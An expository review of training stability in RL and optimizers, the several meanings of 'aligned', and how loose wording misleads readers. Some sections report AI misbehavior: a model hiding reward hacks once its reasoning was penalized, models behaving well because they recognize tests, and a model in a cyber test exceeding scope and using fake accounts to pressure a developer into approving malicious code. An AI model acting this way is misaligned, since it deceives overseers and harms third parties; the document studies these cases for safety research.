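The time until a collapse also depends on the settings. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to reach target numbers with basic arithmetic. GRPO was stable when it made two updates per batch of responses. With one update per batch, it improved at first and then collapsed, so late that the researchers extended these runs to 800 steps. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. The main comparisons in which GRPO stayed stable lasted 500 steps, too short to show whether it would have stayed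 stable for 900.

### One algorithm, opposite reputations

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Think Twice* that they chose GRPO "for its training stability and efficiency". Deng and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO "consistently suffers from training collapse" and that PPO is comparatively stable. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the training differed. Jiao and colleagues trained a model to judge pairs of responses for 400 steps, while Deng and colleagues trained models to search repeatedly and read text from outside sources, which made their later responses less probable. A claim that GRPO is stable is therefore incomplete without the task, the settings and the length of the run.

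The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also help explain why clipping can't be relied on for stability. *Group Causal Policy Optimization for Post-Training Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO's clipping function as "ensuring stable updates". But as Engstrom and colleagues pointed out, every ratio is 1 at the first step on a new batch, so clipping has no effect at that step. If each batch is used for only one update, clipping never has an effect.

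Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that calculates one ratio per response instead of one per token. Zhang and colleagues found that GSPO, like GRPO, stayed stable when they stopped using the ratio as a correction weight, as long as they kept clipping. Those runs lasted only 300 steps, with two updates per batch. With one update per batch, GSPO's ratio would also be 1, so its clipping couldn't prevent a late collapse like GRPO's.

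### Muon, MuonClip and loss spikes

Instability also affects pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Muon is an optimizer used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. It treats the momentum for each table of weights as a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all the strengths to about 1. For example, Muon divides a strength of 10 by about 10 and multiplies a strength of 0.01 by about 100. This often speeds up training, but it can make weights grow out of control.

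The Kimi team introduced MuonClip to make Muon more stable. It limits the weights that produce attention scores, which determine how strongly each token influences the processing of others. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) compares MuonClip with Muon, Soft Musec and SPECTRA on models with 491 million, 613 million and 1.63 billion parameters. At the highest learning rate, Muon did not converge at any size. MuonClip did not converge at the two smaller sizes, and at the largest its loss was much higher than that of Soft Musec and SPECTRA, which were stable at every size. Soft Musec and SPECTRA weaken only the directions that are too strong and leave weak directions weak.

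MuonClip helped only partly because it restrained the weight tables that produce attention scores but left the others large. In the medium-sized model, Muon's weight tables reached norms of 300 to 400, compared with less than 10 for Soft Musec and SPECTRA.

This is good evidence about high learning rates, but the comparison favors the new methods because the same learning rate can give different step sizes in different optimizers. In Liu and colleagues' definitions, Muon's step in each direction equals the learning rate, while Musec's is at most the learning rate times a threshold D, for which they tried values from 0.05 to 1. With D = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.8 gives Musec steps of at most 0.04. Some of the extra tolerance for high learning rates may therefore come from smaller steps. With well-tuned settings, Muon performed about as well as Soft Musec.

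A spike score would also have missed the main difference between the methods, which was how well they recovered. All four had a loss spike near step 400, a predictable response to the training schedule, which at that point raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the span of text that the model could attend to. Soft Musec and SPECTRA recovered quickly, while Muon recovered slowly and ended with a much higher loss.

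The theorem in *Musec* is about convergence, which is yet another property. It guarantees that, on average, the algorithm gets close to a point where the loss has almost no slope, though the loss there can still be high. The theorem covers a version that clips the strengths exactly and returns an average of the parameters from a randomly chosen part of the run, but the experiments used Soft Musec, which approximates the clipping with a smooth function.

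### The Qwen team's condition for stable training

The analysis by Zheng and colleagues falls between a proof and a rule of thumb. It starts from a mismatch in how language models learn from rewards, which is that a grader scores a whole response but most algorithms calculate the update token by token. Also, one program usually generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

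An exact correction weights each response by its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 1 + δ, the weight is

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

The exact product varies too much to be practical. The sum on the right leads to the token-by-token objective that algorithms already use, which is why Zheng and colleagues call that objective a first-order approximation of the true one. Its gradient is close to the true gradient only if the δs are small, which requires the two programs to agree closely and the model to have changed little since it generated the responses.

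The δs must be smaller in longer responses for the sum to stay close to the product. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens. If every δ in a response of that length were 0.0001, the sum would give a weight of 4.3, while the exact product is about 26. In practice some δs are positive and others negative, which brings the two results closer together. For 1,000 tokens with δs alternating between +0.01 and −0.01, the sum gives 1 and the product 0.95.

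The algebra is correct, but it shows only that two gradients are similar. It doesn't establish how small the δs must be, or prove that keeping them small prevents collapse. Even an exact gradient can ruin a model if the steps are too large. The evidence for the link to stability comes from experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

In some of these experiments, the algorithm made one update per batch. The basic algorithm, with a correction for the difference between the two programs, performed best. Removing the correction breaks the approximation, and the run quickly collapsed, as the analysis suggests. Dividing each response's objective by its length also breaks the approximation, but that run stayed stable and only performed worse, so preserving the approximation is not necessary for stability. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless conclude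 that only objectives that preserve it lead to "improved training stability and performance".

Zhang and colleagues saw GRPO collapse with one update per batch and found that it didn't need the correction weight with two. These results also seem to conflict with the Qwen team's, but the two teams removed different corrections. Zhang and colleagues calculated the old and new probabilities with the training program, so their ratio corrected only for changes in the model. The ratio that mattered in the Qwen experiments corrected for differences between the two programs. The lack of that correction may explain why Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs collapsed with one update per batch, although the teams also used different models and tasks.

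The Qwen analysis is more useful than a bare rule of thumb because it identifies two quantities that engineers can measure and reduce, and it predicted that removing the correction would harm training. But the claim that reducing these quantities makes training stable is a heuristic, because no theorem proves it for these runs.

### Stable training toward a harmful goal

None of these measures depends on whether the objective is good. Suppose the pharmacy rewards its chatbot for the number of painkillers that customers buy. The reward might rise smoothly for thousands of steps, with small gradients and no sudden change in entropy, while the chatbot learns to recommend higher and higher doses. A method that prevents collapse would only help the chatbot learn this harmful behavior more reliably. Zheng and colleagues associate stable training with "a lower risk of unexpected behaviors", but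 overdoses would be an expected result of this reward.

The theoretical kind of stability can also make a classifier harder to repair, because it limits the effect of correcting a label as well as the effect of a wrong one. Suppose the classifier's 10,000 training questions include many about overdoses, all labeled "no pharmacist needed". If a pharmacist corrects one of these labels and retrains the classifier using a uniformly stable algorithm with ε = 0.02, the expected loss on any overdose question falls by at most 0.02.

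## What "aligned" means for an objective, a method and a model

Even a stable training run can produce a harmful chatbot. "Aligned" is the usual word for an AI system that fits what people want. But researchers apply it to objectives, to training methods, to test results and to a model's goals, and any of these can be aligned while the others are not. (In work on images and text, "aligned" also has a purely geometric sense. Two networks are aligned if they represent a photo of a dog and the word "dog" by similar lists of numbers. That sense has nothing to do with what people want.)

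### Four uses of the word

An objective is aligned if a model that optimized it perfectly would be acceptable. Researchers call this outer alignment. In 2020, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a definition that requires every model that performs optimally on the objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, to be trying to do what people want. This is stricter than requiring acceptable behavior, because it also covers the models' aims.

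The pharmacy could define its objective as the share of answers that a panel of pharmacists approves after checking each customer's medical records. If the panel never makes mistakes, a chatbot with a perfect score would give no dangerous answers. But the checks take hours, so the pharmacy never trains on this objective and releases a model trained only to imitate text. The objective is aligned, but the model hasn't had what people call alignment training.

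The second use of "aligned" refers to that training. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scopes of Alignment* that people now use "alignment" for the steps between pretraining and the final safeguards. In this sense, an aligned model has gone through preference training such as RLHF, Safe RLHF or DPO. The word describes how the model was trained and doesn't imply anything about how it behaves. If the pharmacy runs DPO on customers' ratings, and customers prefer short answers without warnings, the chatbot is aligned in this sense but fails a test of whether it warns people about overdoses.

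In the third use, a model is aligned if it scores well on tests of its behavior. Suppose pharmacists use a reference book to grade two chatbots on 1,000 questions about drug doses, and both get a perfect score, so both count as aligned. One chatbot gives the correct dose when it can and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The other gives whatever answer the pharmacists are most likely to approve. Both give the same answers for drugs in the book, but for a drug released last week, the second chatbot invents a dose that sounds right.

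In the fourth use, "aligned" means that a model has the intended goals, which is how those two chatbots differ. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of this idea that Christiano calls intent alignment, which means that a system is trying to behave as the people who deploy it intend. Researchers can't observe a model's goals directly, so they have to infer them from its behavior, its internal activity and the way it was trained. "Goal" is shorthand for a pattern that should also predict what the model does in untested situations.

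The fourth use doesn't imply the others either. A chatbot that tries to give correct doses may know too little about medicine to pass the test.

### What 281 papers were aligning

A paper may make clear which of these uses of "aligned" it means and still not specify what the model should be aligned to. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews how language processing researchers handle this in work on "sociotechnical" alignment, which concerns whether AI behavior is socially desirable.

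The review started with 37,260 English abstracts published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing research. It kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "value" and "preferences". A program grouped these by topic, and removing groups such as medical text processing and code generation left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and found 497 papers that focused on alignment, 281 of which were about text and had a sociotechnical focus.

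The annotators also labeled what each paper was trying to align, and used "underspecified" if the abstract didn't make this clear. A paper could have several labels. "Underspecified" was the most common label, ahead of "safety". They also reported that key terms such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" varied substantially in meaning.

Dönmez and Falenska also closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, and a selection of the others. This makes their evidence stronger than labels alone, since a precise paper can have a vague abstract. They found that papers often leave unclear what is being aligned, to what standard, and for which people. Some papers measure "values" with established psychology questionnaires, while others use the word for whatever preferences a dataset records, or for directions in a model's internal activity.

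An automatic grouping of the abstracts put 75 papers under optimizing for preferences, 66 under values, morals and culture, 45 under bias and fairness, 32 under safety constraints, 25 under fitting individual users, 21 under transfer between languages, and 17 under factual accuracy and consistency. One of these papers could report "better alignment" because its chatbot contradicts itself less often, and another because its chatbot's opinions match those in a survey of a country's population.

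The review covers one research community and one kind of alignment, so it doesn't show how often papers in other areas, such as reinforcement learning theory, leave the word undefined.

### When the right objective trains a worse model

Autor and colleagues give exact definitions for a case in which people can write down what they want. In their example, a program checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. A patient may die if the program misses a case, while a false alarm is only an inconvenience, so suppose that doctors consider a miss 99 times as bad. The usual approach is to put this ratio into the training objective, which penalizes errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other errors.

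The alternative is to train with the ordinary, unweighted objective and apply the ratio afterwards. If the program estimates the probability of pneumonia as q, and there are only two possible diagnoses, the adjusted prediction is

99q/(99q + 1 − q).

An estimate of 1% becomes 50%, so the program reports pneumonia whenever its estimate is above 1%.

With perfect learning, weighted training and ordinary training with the adjustment would both lead to the best possible decisions, so both objectives have an acceptable optimum. In practice, weighted training produced a worse model, even when judged by the weighted loss it was meant to minimize. That loss averaged 0.805 over five training runs, compared with 0.749 for ordinary training with the adjustment. The best run of weighted training (0.796) was worse than the worst run of ordinary training with the adjustment (0.755).

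Autor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment that an objective can lack. Internal alignment requires that training on a loss function produce the model that does best on it. External alignment requires that the model, combined with a rule for turning its predictions into decisions, give people the highest expected benefit. Weighted training for pneumonia failed both tests. Its measured benefit to people was 0.292, compared with 0.309 for the alternative. The external failure was less general than the internal one. For two of the four lung and heart conditions tested, the benefit was the same to three decimal places, although weighted training still produced a higher weighted loss.

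Their explanation is that the weights reduce the reward for learning. Under the weighted objective, the best prediction is about 92% for a patient whose true probability is 10%, and 99% for one whose true probability is 50%. Because the predictions are nearly the same for such different patients, the program gains little by learning to tell them apart. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that weighting makes training worse. Autor and colleagues note that weighting might even help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

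The definitions are exact because the setting is narrow. They require someone to assign a number to every combination of decision and true condition, which is possible for pneumonia but not for everything a chatbot might write. The tests are also weaker than the definitions. If ordinary training beats weighted training, then weighted training isn't the best possible and is therefore misaligned, but ordinary training may be misaligned too.

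### Many requirements instead of one objective

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider cases where nobody can write down a single objective. They propose a list of specific requirements instead, and ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet new ones. They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new examples.

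Each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of situations and a threshold τ. The goal is to minimize

P(E[ℓ] > τ),

where E averages over the situations in D and P is the probability over requirements drawn at random from some larger collection. For the pharmacy, one requirement might be that at most 1% of questions about children's doses get a wrong answer, and another that at most 10% of questions about opening hours do. Getting the opening hours right every time can't make up for wrong doses, because a requirement that is already met earns nothing more. This avoids some of the safety compensation that weakens Safe RLHF, though each requirement is still an average.

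Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a theorem about how much testing a chatbot needs. Suppose the pharmacy wants to reject any chatbot that misses more than 5% of requirements by over 5 percentage points, and accepts a 5% risk of letting one through. It then needs to draw 120 requirements at random, ask 139 new questions for each, and accept the chatbot only if it passes all 120. The total of 16,680 questions is feasible. The theorem assumes that the chatbot was finished before the test and that nobody uses the results to improve it.

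The certificate is weaker than it sounds, because the test isn't designed to catch a chatbot with a 6% error rate on every requirement that has a 1% limit. The test can also reject good chatbots, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge. If every limit is 1%, a chatbot fails a requirement by making two errors in 139 questions. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail at least one of the 120 requirements about 65% of the time.

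Their theorem about training is further from practice. The algorithm trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one of the models at random whenever it needs an answer. With high probability, this mixture meets every training requirement. The proof assumes that some single model meets all of them with room to spare, and that each round of training gets close to the best possible result. The number of rounds in the theorem is

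32 · ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ²,

where n is the number of requirements, δ is the permitted risk of failure and ρ is the room to spare, minus any shortfall in training. No model can beat a 1% limit by more than 0.01, so with 120 requirements and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.5 million rounds, each of which trains a model. Asking more questions per round lowers the number, but the general bound never gets below about 96,000.

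Both results depend on the collection of requirements. If it omits drug interactions, a chatbot can pass every test and still recommend a deadly combination. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that two problems remain open: choosing requirements that capture what people want, and proving that success in training carries over to unseen requirements. Their framework makes the third use of "aligned" more exact by specifying what a test score implies about other tests from the same collection, but it doesn't establish anything about a model's goals.

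The paper also defines a "mis-alignment gap", which is the average squared violation over the whole collection of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A chatbot that fails every requirement equally badly therefore has a gap of zero. The paper warns that a small gap is reassuring only if violations on the training requirements are also small, but the name suggests that a small gap is reassuring by itself.

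### Fewer mentions of shortcuts, more shortcuts

A training signal can improve a measure of alignment while the behavior that the measure is meant to track gets worse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through an unintended shortcut, such as writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for such shortcuts. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

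Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in hacking-related words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their typical features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have left about 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the 126 unmentioned, so the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

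This small run wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since models may learn more shortcuts during training anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

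### A method whose effect depends on the starting model

People also call training methods aligned, or assume they are at least harmless. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or across several attempts at the same prompt. It is cheap because it needs few or no human labels, but a model trained this way can still be consistently wrong.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on open models they had trained to misbehave. Some models hacked their rewards. Some showed emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Others relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and others sycophantically agreed with users who gave a wrong answer to a math problem.

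One of the methods, activation consistency training (ACT), pairs a neutral prompt with one that adds something that might bias the answer, such as the user's opinion. ACT trains the model so that its internal activity on the second prompt matches its activity on the first.

| Failure | Runs in which it became less common, across methods | Average change with ACT, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
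| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 |

ACT almost always reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it usually made sycophantic models more sycophantic, even though earlier researchers had used it to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier models usually answered neutral prompts without flattery, so ACT spread that behavior to the biased prompts. Their own models often gave sycophantic answers to neutral prompts too, and ACT reinforced those answers.

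The model's earlier training also mattered. When Africa and Mani built sycophantic models from the base versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. When they started from versions that had already gone through instruction tuning and RLHF, the average change was −0.2 points. A claim that consistency training improves alignment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting model and the behavior.

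A run that reduced reward hacking could still make a model comply more with harmful requests. The average harmful compliance score on the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

The paper also proves a theorem that generating several answers and training on the highest-scoring one makes misalignment more common when higher-scoring answers tend to be more misaligned, and less common when they tend to be less so. In the experiments, however, scores and misalignment were only weakly related, and training on a single answer without selection often worked about as well. Africa and Mani conclude that the theorem doesn't explain most of their results. They think the main cause is that the answers used for training differ from the model's usual ones, although selection may still contribute to sycophancy.

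These models had artificial faults, and other language models judged much of their behavior, so the exact percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot. But the experiments are strong evidence against assuming that consistency training is harmless.

### Does an aligned system have to be safe?

Khlaaf's self-driving car, which reaches the correct lane but forces other drivers to brake hard, does what its makers asked for without being safe.

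But makers can intend to avoid harm. Autor and colleagues say that an aligned diagnostic program should act like an ethical physician and err on the side of reporting pneumonia. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the true objective for a self-driving car as driving "safely and comfortably", and include avoiding hazards among its requirements. If being aligned includes meeting that intention, Khlaaf's car was never aligned, because its makers surely didn't want to endanger other drivers.

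This reply works for harms somebody foresaw. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has the goal of recommending safe doses, and correctly tells customers to take two tablets of a painkiller. The manufacturer then doubles the strength of each tablet without telling the pharmacy. The chatbot still has the goal the pharmacy intended, but customers now take twice the safe dose.

Under the narrower and more common meaning of intent, Khlaaf is right that alignment doesn't guarantee safety, especially if the people who deploy the system want to harm someone. Defenders of the reply could use a broader meaning and say that the pharmacy intended nobody to come to harm for any reason, so the chatbot wasn't fully aligned. Alignment would then imply safety by definition. But to establish that the chatbot was aligned, the pharmacy would have to examine the packaging, the supply chain and the customers' habits,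 as safety engineers already do. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about which word to use for the result.

A system can also be safe without being aligned. A chatbot with harmful goals can do no damage if a pharmacist checks every answer, or if the chatbot is not capable enough to carry out its plans.

### Evidence about a whole model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether misalignment in its Claude models could lead to catastrophic harm. It distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in some contexts, rather than simply calling the models aligned. It claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely".

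Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training that the current models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If models behave well because they recognize tests, that could weaken both the assessment of the current models and the evidence from earlier ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says such awareness may be more common than it believes.

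METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

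METR's review supports the conclusion that the risk was low, but not that the models are aligned. Its conclusion about safety may no longer hold as models become more capable. The review was also fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

A 2026 incident illustrates how hard it is to infer a model's goals from its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*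 (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models noticing that they were being evaluated. Better training should also improve their behavior in ordinary use, but if they noticed the test, the better score is little evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Repeating the same test wouldn't settle the question, because a model that recognized it once would probably recognize it again.

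## How loose wording misleads readers and users

Many of the alignment papers that Dönmez and Falenska reviewed leave their terms undefined, but even a paper that defines every term can mislead readers. Readers may take a technical word in its everyday sense or read only the title. They may also learn about the result from a later paper that leaves out its conditions, or use software that doesn't meet those conditions.

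### Borrowed meanings

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes three ways researchers misuse words. One is the suggestive definition, which gives a technical meaning to a word that already has an attractive everyday one, as when researchers named a task "reading comprehension" and a technique "curiosity". The word keeps its everyday associations without anyone having to argue that they apply. "Safe" works the same way in the name Safe RLHF, where it refers to a limit on an average score.

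In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized the practice of naming parts of a program after what they are supposed to do. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer might name a procedure UNDERSTAND and then treat the name as evidence that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same test works for training methods. If Dai and colleagues had called Safe RLHF "Method 34", they could still have reported that it lowers the average score from a cost model, but few readers would have assumed that it prevents every harmful response.

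Overloading means giving a new meaning to a term that already has a precise technical one. "Deconvolution" originally meant reversing convolution, a mathematical operation, but many neural network papers use it for a different operation. "Stable" is also overloaded, since learning theorists and engineers use it for different properties.

Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the term "suitcase word" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for a word that packs several meanings together. Two papers that both discuss "interpretability", or both call a model "aligned", may seem to be about the same thing when they use the word for different concepts. Lipton and Steinhardt accept suitcase words as names for broad aims, such as "artificial intelligence" in the name of a university department, but find them confusing in technical arguments.

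### Lost qualifiers

People sometimes leave out a qualifier when they describe a theorem. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible answers rather than one, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This probability is an average over cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people mistakenly describe it as applying to the specific set in front of them.

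A guarantee that holds on average can mislead an individual patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives an example in which a doctor's statements are accurate for 95% of patients on average but for none of those under 25. This can happen if patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total. A 20-year-old who hears only "95% guaranteed" can't know that the doctor's statement about them is certain to be wrong.

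Papers also drop qualifiers when they cite one another, as happened with Soft-SPIBB's safety proof and TRPO's monotonic improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt give another example. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a popular technique for training deep networks, said the technique works because it reduces "internal covariate shift", but never specified how to measure that shift. A later paper called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train, although other research suggests that the batch normalization paper's explanation may be wrong.

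### Software that doesn't meet a theorem's conditions

The clearest examples of this problem come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. An algorithm has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S, using D) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, using D′) + δ,

where δ is tiny. With ε = 1, one person's record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, apart from δ. Algorithms achieve this by adding random noise.

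DP-SGD trains models under this limit. The usual analysis assumes that every record has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Sampling this way is slow for large datasets, so engineers often shuffle the records and divide them into equal batches, but still report the ε for independent sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the guarantees for the two procedures can differ substantially.

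Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference by simulating an attacker who tries to tell whether training used a particular record. The attacker's success rate gives a lower estimate of the true ε. For an image classifier with a reported ε of 1 and batches of 100, the estimate was 3.46, which lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of about 32. With batches of 1,000, the estimate was 0.96, so the test found no violation. Large gaps often appeared only with small batches and strong attackers, but differential privacy is supposed to hold in all settings and against any attacker. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still favor shuffling.

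A default setting can also break a guarantee. Diffprivlib, a privacy library from IBM, needs the lowest and highest possible values to calculate a private average. If the user doesn't specify them, the library takes them from the data, prints a warning and still returns an answer. This leaks information because the highest value in a salary dataset, for example, is somebody's actual salary.

### What users and readers conclude

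*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) points to growing published criticism that machine-learning papers overstate their claims. Most of this criticism concerns the papers themselves, and no published experiment seems to have tested what engineers conclude when a paper calls a training method safe, conservative, stable or aligned. The nearest evidence comes from research on privacy and medicine.

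In *I inherently just trust that it works*, Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) watched 17 data analysts calculate a private average. Nine used Diffprivlib and eight used OpenDP, a stricter library that stops with an error when something is missing.

| | Diffprivlib | OpenDP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| Average time | 7.5 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Average number of errors encountered | 1.5 | 7.3 |

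The other six Diffprivlib users realized their mistake only after the researchers prompted them. Five of the nine saw the warning about missing limits, two of them only after someone pointed it out. The less experienced of the five misunderstood the warning or played it down. Both libraries link to the research papers behind their algorithms. One analyst said that such a link increased their trust, but none of the 17 opened one.

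Descriptions of a guarantee can also raise false expectations. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. Some read one of six descriptions of differential privacy, based on 76 the researchers found in company documents, news stories and academic papers, and a control group read none. Everyone then judged whether various leaks were possible.

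One description said that people incur "almost no risk by joining the dataset". People who read it had 2.6 times the control group's odds of believing that hackers couldn't learn their information. This belief is correct if people's own devices add noise to the data before sending it. It is usually false if an organization collects the exact records and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, because hackers could steal the original records. The descriptions in the study didn't specify which arrangement applied, and neither did most real ones.

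The researchers didn't correct for testing many effects at once, but 18 of their 36 comparisons between a description and the control group were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two. However, none of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data.

Users can also trust a guarantee too little. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, gave 15 data users two versions of Wikipedia's page-view statistics. Rounding, which gives no formal guarantee, protected one version, and differential privacy protected the other. Several participants wrongly assumed that the differentially private version was less private because it was more useful.

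The best experiments on wording come from medicine, where researchers use "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Isabelle Boutron's team tested its effect on 300 clinicians in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They chose cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure but had spin in the abstract's conclusion. Half the clinicians read an original abstract, and the other half read one rewritten without spin. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They were also more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected the impression.

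Spin seems to affect patients and caregivers too. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), they rated treatments 1.7 to 2.3 points higher after reading health news stories with spin, a large effect of about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. Even in medicine, though, few researchers have studied readers. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports and found only two that examined how spin affects interpretation, and only one of those considered actual decisions.

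These studies make it plausible that a reassuring word changes what engineers expect, even expert ones. The sizes of the effects can't be applied to engineers, because the medical trials changed whole conclusions rather than a single word, and the privacy survey asked members of the public. Song and colleagues studied the users most similar to engineers, but only 17 of them, and the two libraries in their study differed in much more than wording.

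### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark's name can mislead readers, just as a method's can. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capability score. This score is the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed.

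| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
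| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability, so a developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model.

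They also found that two measures of the same property can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a penalty for inaccurate answers to the squared calibration error. Suppose one model is always 80% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.07 for the first. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

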